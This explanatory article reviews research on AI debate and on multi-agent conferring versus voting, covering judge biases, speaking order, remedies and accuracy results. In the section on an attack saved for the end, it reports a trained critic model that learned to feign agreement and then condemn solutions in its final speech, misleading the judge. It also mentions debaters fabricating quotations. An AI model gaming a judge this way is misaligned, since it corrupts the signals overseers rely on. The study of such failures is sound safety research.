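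The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study gave them to the right and the wrong side equally often. Padding had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but the study was too small to establish an effect for any one trick. Judges reported biased rhetoric in 55% of the rewritten debates, only slightly more often than in the originals (49%), which had none. Only 30% of those who read a rewritten debate correctly named the side using biased rhetoric. Those judges chose that side less often than other judges did (48% against 63%).

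This is good evidence that rhetoric can influence people even when they read both sides. It is weaker evidence on whether a reply can undo that influence, because the researchers left the opponent's speeches unchanged. The opponent's rebuttal addressed the original argument and never mentioned the fallacy or jargon in the new one. In that respect, the debate resembled a double consultancy, where neither side responds to the other. The researchers also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges and pushed none the other way, so average rhetoric would probably have less effect.

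A fairer test of rounds would let the opponent read the rewritten argument and write a new rebuttal. If the 8.6-point effect then shrank, that would be direct evidence that replies reduce how much fluency sways judges.

### The advantage of speaking last

The last speaker can make a claim that nobody will answer, and model judges seem to reward speaking last. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, Liu, Liu and He (2024) had GPT-3.5 judge 1,300 debates from debate.org, a website where users argued in writing and readers voted. They chose debates of three to five rounds, and the last speaker had won the readers' vote in exactly half of them. GPT-3.5 picked the last speaker in 63% to 67% of the debates, depending on what the prompt called the two sides. GPT-4 showed the same tendency. Both models have since been replaced, and newer judges may be less biased.

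Carro and colleagues found a similar bias in their 2025 study, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge and three speeches per side. In sequential debates, the second speaker had a significant advantage. That speaker both speaks last and has one more chance to reply, so the results don't show which of these causes the advantage.

The evidence about people is less clear. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This gap could reflect an advantage for the first speaker, but it could also come entirely from differences between the stories. The true side spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, and the researchers never reversed the order within a story. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29% on the hardest story to 72% on the easiest.

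Speaking last also differs from the advantage in the toy model. A debate has only one last speech, however many rounds it has, so the advantage doesn't automatically accumulate. Votes on debate.org fit this. The side arguing against the proposition, which usually spoke last, won 63% of three-round debates, 55% of four-round debates and 62% of five-round debates. That side may have won for other reasons, but it didn't win more often in longer debates.

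### An attack saved for the end

Extra speeches can still make the final speech more valuable if a debater learns to save the attack for it, as happened in training runs by Wells and colleagues. Their proposer and critic both started as the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and debated solutions to the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. The two-speech version ended after the critique, while in the four-speech version the proposer replied and the critic then spoke again.

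In both versions, the critic habitually condemned every solution. In the longer one, it also learned to open by agreeing that the solution was correct, which left the proposer with nothing to rebut. It then condemned the solution in strong language in the final speech. The debate still had four speeches, but it was in effect a two-speech debate because the proposer had to reply before the critic attacked.

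The verdicts of the weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B, became much less accurate after about 50 training steps of the four-speech version, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The same thing happened more slowly and less severely when the judge was an untrained copy of the Qwen3 model, which had judged almost perfectly at the start.

The proposer's accuracy kept rising anyway, probably in part because the training method compares eight attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that receive more reward than the average. Suppose the judge has become so harsh that it accepts only 10% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones. Its verdicts are nearly useless as labels, but a right answer receives five times as much reward as a wrong one on average, so training still favours right answers. It would no longer do so if the judge rejected everything.

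With the weaker judge, proposers trained with either version of debate were more accurate than those trained by the judge without a critic, but less accurate than those trained on the true answers. Wells and colleagues spent more effort on the debate prompts than on those for the version without a critic. The published comparison uses a single random seed, so we can't tell from it whether two speeches or four worked better. They say a run costs about $250, so repeating it is affordable.

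Extra speeches can give debaters a new way to fool the judge, and when this happened, the judge's verdicts got worse before the proposer's answers did. A developer who only wants a better proposer might tolerate that for a while, but a developer who wants to use the debates to label answers as right or wrong could not.

None of these experiments directly tests whether a fluent liar gains an advantage with each round. To test this, researchers could pair strong debaters with weak ones, take a verdict from a different group of judges after each round, and report accuracy separately for debates where the stronger side was right and those where it was wrong. The total word count would have to stay the same however many rounds there were, to separate the effect of more rounds from that of more text.

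### Do the remedies work?

Wells and colleagues suggest having both sides write their final speeches at the same time. The critic would then no longer have the last word, and the proposer could restate the case for the solution. But the proposer still couldn't answer an attack that first appears in the critic's final speech. A rule against new material at the end would deal with this better. In the detective debates, for example, rebuttals could reinterpret evidence but not introduce new evidence. Under such a rule, a critic who began by agreeing would have no objection to develop later. But someone has to enforce the rule, and a weak judge may not notice that an objection is new.

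Simultaneous speeches have to appear on the page in some order. Khan and colleagues therefore judged every debate twice, with the debaters' positions swapped, and Carro and colleagues did the same in their 2026 experiments. If a judge always favours whichever side comes second, the two verdicts cancel out. Swapping prevents an unfair advantage but doesn't make the judge any better, since two opposite verdicts contain no information about who is right. It also doubles the number of judgements needed. Conflicting verdicts can still warn that a verdict is unreliable, and they do this better than the judge's own confidence. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict after a swap while remaining more than 98% confident.

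Swapping the order of the speeches doesn't work for sequential debates, because a reply makes no sense before the speech it answers. Experimenters can only run the debate again with the other side opening. This is fair on average, but it produces a different debate, so it can't show whether the judge would have judged the original one differently.

Verified quotations are the most reliable remedy where they apply. A simple program can check whether a passage appears in a text, with no judgement needed. In Khan and colleagues' debates, this check exposed quotations that weaker debaters had made up. It only helps if the judge heeds the result, though, and some of their model judges believed quotations marked as unverified despite instructions not to. A debater can also mislead with a genuine quotation, for example by leaving out the next sentence. An opponent with another turn can supply that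 sentence, so verification works better with a second round. In mathematical arguments, a program can similarly check calculations, but many disputed steps are not calculations.

Length limits reduce verbosity, but they don't prevent a debater from stating a falsehood briefly and confidently. The persuasion studies suggest that they matter at least as much as limits on the number of rounds.

The remaining proposal is to punish critics for false objections. Suppose a critic gains 1 point when the judge accepts an objection, loses $L$ points when the judge rejects it, and gets nothing for staying silent. If the judge accepts a certain kind of objection with probability $a$, raising it pays on average only when

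$$a - (1-a)L > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad a > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

If a failed bluff carries no penalty, any bluff that might work is worth trying. A penalty of 3 makes a bluff worthwhile only if the judge falls for it more than 75% of the time. This would discourage most bluffing, but a judge as weak as Llama 3.1 8B became might be fooled often enough to keep it worthwhile.

The same penalty applies to honest objections that are hard to explain. If a critic finds a real but subtle flaw and the judge would accept the explanation only 60% of the time, the critic does better by staying silent, and the wrong answer goes unchallenged. A smaller penalty of 1 would lower the threshold to 50%, so the critic would report the flaw, but it would also gain from bluffs that work 60% of the time. No choice of $L$ can separate a bluff from an honest objection that the judge finds equally convincing. Separating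 them requires a judge who can check the objection, or a further speech that helps the judge check it.

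## Should several models confer or vote independently?

In multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question, then read each other's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. There is no separate judge, and the most common final answer wins. Unlike debaters before a judge, these models are never required to defend a false answer or penalized for changing their answers, so "conferring" describes the method better than "debate". The alternative is to take a vote on the first answers, which requires less computation.

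### What independence is worth

Suppose five models answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which happens with probability

$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 \approx 0.84.$$

If all five make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and four of the five answers add nothing.

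Often the five "models" are five samples from one model. Voting then helps only if the model's mistakes vary from sample to sample. A model that gets 70% of questions right may have a 70% chance on every question, or it may always fail on the same 30%. A vote among five samples raises accuracy to 84% in the first case and leaves it at 70% in the second. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) found examples close to both extremes in one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Voting among five samples raised its accuracy on arithmetic from 81% to 99%, but on medical questions only from 78.7% to 79.4%. The arithmetic errors were probably random slips, while the medical errors came from gaps in knowledge that every sample shared.

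### The original claim for conferring

Much of the interest in conferring goes back to *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Each model first answered alone, then received the other models' answers and reasoning and was told to use them as advice in updating its own answer. Du and colleagues reported that conferring beat both a single model and a majority vote, with little further gain after about four rounds. They also saw models agree confidently on wrong answers.

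Choi and colleagues suspect that part of conferring's early advantage came from how researchers extracted the answers. A program picks the final answer out of each response, and it sometimes misreads a correct one. On school mathematics problems, conferring scored 75% and voting 67% with the 2023 extraction method. When Choi and colleagues told the models to state the final answer in a fixed format, conferring scored 89% and voting 94%. The choice of format can therefore reverse the result, but this doesn't show how much of the original gain was an artefact, because they used newer models than the 2023 study.

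### Why conferring may change nothing on average

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect little from conferring. Picture a model's belief as an urn with seven balls for the right answer and three for a wrong one. To answer, the model draws a ball at random and puts it back. It then looks at all five models' answers, including its own, and adds one matching ball for each. If all five start with the same urn, 3.5 of the answers are right on average, so the expected share of right balls in the next round is

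$$\frac{7 + 3.5}{10 + 5} = 0.7,$$

exactly what it was before. Five right answers would raise the share to 80% and two would lower it to 60%, but across all the possibilities the gains and losses cancel. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale, which means that its expected value after the next step always equals its value now, whatever has happened so far.

Even if conferring leaves each model's average accuracy unchanged, it can make the group's vote worse. In the urn example, the majority is right 84% of the time before the models confer and 83% of the time after one round. If each answer added ten balls instead of one, so that the models gave each other much more weight, the majority would be right 78% of the time after conferring. This happens because the models have all seen the same five answers, so an unlucky first round misleads all of them.

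The proof assumes that each model's belief matches the average belief of the models it reads, which is true when identical models all read each other. It also assumes that models only count answers, so an answer has the same weight whether its explanation is brilliant or foolish. The theorem therefore shows that sharing answers alone can't help, but leaves open whether exchanging reasons can.

### What voting delivered by itself

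Choi and colleagues tested five copies of a model on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. These are the averages when every model read all the others:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of conferring | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
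| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The researchers also tried letting each model read only some of the others' answers, and having one central model combine the answers. The best of the nine combinations of layout and length improved on a single model by 1.7 points with Qwen and 7.9 with Llama. A plain vote improved on a single model by 4.9 and 10.4 points. Voting therefore accounts for the whole gain, and conferring reduced it.

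For Qwen, this result depends heavily on 100 arithmetic questions, where voting scored 99% and two rounds of conferring scored 76%. On the other six sets, the two methods tied at about 73%. With Llama, voting stayed more than two points ahead even without the arithmetic questions. In a smaller check with three copies of GPT-4, one round of conferring changed accuracy by a point or less on each of four sets.

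Choi and colleagues describe the models' average individual accuracy as essentially flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. That holds for medicine and common sense, but on formal logic, Qwen's average fell from 49% after the first round to 40% after the fifth. Their round-by-round figures also start only after the models have read each other's answers once. On arithmetic, Qwen was right 81% of the time alone and 54% after that first exchange, so conferring sometimes clearly made the models less accurate.

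One remedy was to have a model keep its answer whenever it matched the previous round's majority. This raised Qwen's two-round average from 73% to 76%, still slightly below the plain vote. Another test used the answer key to freeze every right answer as soon as it appeared, and accuracy after five rounds reached 83%. Nobody could do this in practice, but it shows that models often reached right answers during the discussion and then abandoned them.

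### When conferring beats voting

The theorem has prompted several replies, most of which change its assumptions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses it alongside a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that conferring can beat a majority vote. The two results are compatible because Hu and colleagues model discussion as inference about an underlying concept, while Choi and colleagues model it as counting. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a private critique to the urn model. In this version, if training makes a model's critique of the discussion favour the right answer even slightly, belief in that answer rises on average.

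In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether real models respond to reasons. They took correct and incorrect explanations from earlier discussions, removed every mention of the answer and matched the explanations in length. They then showed one or the other to a model choosing among the same candidate answers. In all four combinations of model and question set, the correct explanations moved models further towards the right answer than the incorrect ones did, which simple counting can't explain.

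Zhao and colleagues divide the effect of conferring into three parts. Let $V$ be the share of questions on which the first vote is right, $H$ the share on which somebody has the right answer but it loses the vote, and $N$ the share on which nobody has it. Then

$$\text{gain over voting} = H R + N I - V L,$$

where $R$ is the fraction of losing right answers that conferring rescues, $I$ the fraction of missing answers it discovers, and $L$ the fraction of correct votes it spoils. For example, suppose that out of 100 questions the vote gets 70 right, a right answer loses the vote on 12, and nobody has it on 18. If conferring rescues 6 of the 12, discovers 1 of the 18 and spoils 4 of the 70, it gains three questions. Spoiling one correct vote in ten would cancel the whole gain.

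The experiments compared three rounds of conferring among four copies of a small model with a vote among 20 independent answers, to keep the computing budgets similar. Averaged over eight sets of questions, conferring scored 74.8% and voting 71.6% with Qwen3-4B; with OLMo 3 7B, the scores were 60.1% and 58.2%. Most of conferring's lead with Qwen comes from a single set of 60 questions on morality, without which the lead is less than one percentage point. With OLMo, voting did better on both mathematics sets, but conferring did better on the other sets taken together.

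Conferring does better here than in Choi and colleagues' results, perhaps because the models are newer. Zhao and colleagues found no gain from conferring with the older Qwen2.5-3B, but a persistent gain with Qwen3-4B under the same procedure. Conferring may be no better than voting when models can't tell good reasons from bad ones.

A group also needs at least one member to produce the right answer before it can recognise it. Zhao and colleagues made copies of each model with small random changes to its weights, then chose teams whose members tended to succeed on different questions. In repeated runs, these teams beat ordinary conferring by about one to two points.

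To get more variety, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, generated ten first answers and started the discussion with the five most varied. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of questions with at least one correct starting answer from 79% to 91%. They also trained models to give an accurate confidence score with each answer and to take the others' scores into account. With both changes, conferring beat the plain vote on every question set they report, by 0.2 to 7.1 points. But the plain vote used neither the extra first answers nor the trained models, so some of the gain probably comes from those rather than from conferring.

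### Who speaks first

In the experiments described so far, the models revise their answers at the same time. If they speak in turn, the order affects which answer wins. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, grouped two copies of a weaker model with one stronger model. Each model spoke once per round for four rounds and could read everything said before its turn. The stronger model spoke either first or last, and a majority vote on the final answers decided the group's answer. The study covered ten pairings of models and 798 multiple-choice questions.

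| | Stronger model first | Stronger model last |
|---|---|---|
| Group adopts the stronger model's answer | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| Group is right | 68.8% | 66.4% |

The first row counts only questions on which the two kinds of model had disagreed when answering alone and the group settled on one of those two answers. Speaking first gave the stronger model 21 points more influence on these questions, but the group's accuracy rose by only 2.3 points. This is partly because influence matters only on these questions, about 45% of the total, and the stronger model was sometimes wrong on them.

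One question was what determines the standard dimensions of a key, the small metal part that locks a wheel to a shaft. Answering alone, the stronger model correctly chose the diameter of the shaft. When it answered last, after both weaker models had chosen the thickness of the key, it adopted their answer at once and never mentioned its own, even though neither had argued against it. A plain vote would have recorded the right answer, although it would still have lost by two to one.

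Xu and colleagues then told the stronger model to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and to resist changing its answer without strong evidence. On the question about the key, it now defended the shaft's diameter as the answer, and both weaker models agreed. Across all the questions, with the stronger model still speaking last, the instructions raised its influence by 9.6 points and the group's accuracy by 1.6. Also making the weaker models more accommodating increased the stronger model's influence further, but accuracy fell by almost a point, evidently because the weaker models had something to contribute.

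This bias towards the first speaker is the opposite of that found in some model judges, which favour the last speaker. Unlike a judge, which has no answer of its own to abandon, a model in the group may drop its answer before stating it.

Conferring still did much better here than a vote would have. The two weaker group members were copies of one model, run on settings that remove most randomness, so they would nearly always have agreed and outvoted the stronger model. The weaker model alone was right only 41% of the time, and the stronger one 62%. Xu and colleagues' groups did better than either, whichever model spoke first. A fairer comparison would be with several independent answers from the stronger model, which the study did not test.

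### Agreement is not accuracy

Models that confer usually end up agreeing, which makes the process look successful. In a pilot on 50 difficult science questions, Xu and colleagues found that unanimity and accuracy both rose over the first few rounds and had mostly levelled off by the fourth. But the two need not rise together. In the urn model, beliefs settle over time while average accuracy never changes.

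The results from one of Zhao and colleagues' teams, tested on 300 questions from several school and university subjects, show what growing agreement can cost:

| | First answers | After three rounds | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 72.3% | 75.7% | 76.3% |
| At least one model is right | 84.0% | 77.7% | 76.3% |

The vote's accuracy rose by four points, while the share of questions that at least one model answered correctly fell by almost eight. After five rounds the vote's accuracy equalled that share, so there were no right answers left in the minority for further rounds to recover. In a separate check, almost all of the benefit had arrived by round two. Averaged over four teams and five sets of questions, accuracy was 76.5% on the first answers, 78.3% after two rounds and 78.5% after three, with the same method of choosing the final answer each time.

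Agreement also becomes weaker evidence once models have conferred. If the five independent voters, each right 70% of the time, all give the same answer, it is right about 99% of the time. If they instead confer and everyone always adopts the first majority's answer, they are unanimous on every question but right on only 84%. Someone who sees only the final answers can't tell a question that all five models solved on their own from one that first split them three to two. Saving the first answers before the models confer is easy and keeps that information.

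Discussion does not always move a group towards the truth, even when some members already believe it. In Carro and colleagues' panels of identical models, minorities with a true belief gave it up more readily than those with a false one.

### When models know different things

Conferring has the clearest advantage when no model could answer alone. Suppose three models each read one document about a contract. The first learns that cancelling requires 90 days' notice, the second that the customer gave notice on 1 March, and the third that the contract renews on 1 May. Each model can only guess whether the customer cancelled in time, so a vote would just combine three guesses. If they share what they have read, all three can work out that the notice came about a month late. One exchange is enough to share the facts, and later rounds can help only with reasoning about them.

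Copies of one model with the same prompt have no private facts to share, but they may still have different ideas. Sharing those ideas is useful when a good one is hard to find but easy to recognise, such as an exam timetable with no clashes. Models from different developers fall between these copies and models given different facts, because they learned from different data.

*Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. The models had to judge whether a character's behaviour followed local custom, broke it or did neither. Seven small models worked in all 21 possible pairs. Each model answered, commented once on its partner's answer and then answered again. If the two still disagreed, a larger model decided, so this design is partly a debate before a judge.

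Some pairs of models made largely different mistakes. Llama-3 and EXAONE-3, a Korean and English model, were each right about 64% of the time alone, and at least one of them was right on 87.5% of the stories, close to the roughly 87% expected if their mistakes were independent. Llama-3 and Aya-23, a model trained on 23 languages, had similar individual accuracy, but at least one of them was right on only 72.9% of the stories, so they shared most of their mistakes.

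Llama-3 and EXAONE-3 had more correct answers to share than Llama-3 and Aya-23, but did not do better. After the models conferred, with the larger one settling disagreements, the first pair reached 75.4% accuracy and the second 77.0%. The first pair failed to use many of the right answers it already had. The second found some that neither model had given alone, since Aya-23's revised answers were right 77.5% of the time. Commenting on another model's answer can evidently help a model correct its own, even when the two have much the same knowledge.

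Most pairs of models were more accurate when they conferred than when each model worked alone. But the larger model that settled their disagreements scored 79.2% by itself, and only two of the 21 pairs matched that score in the standard version of the test. Anyone who could run the larger model would usually have got more accurate answers by asking it directly.
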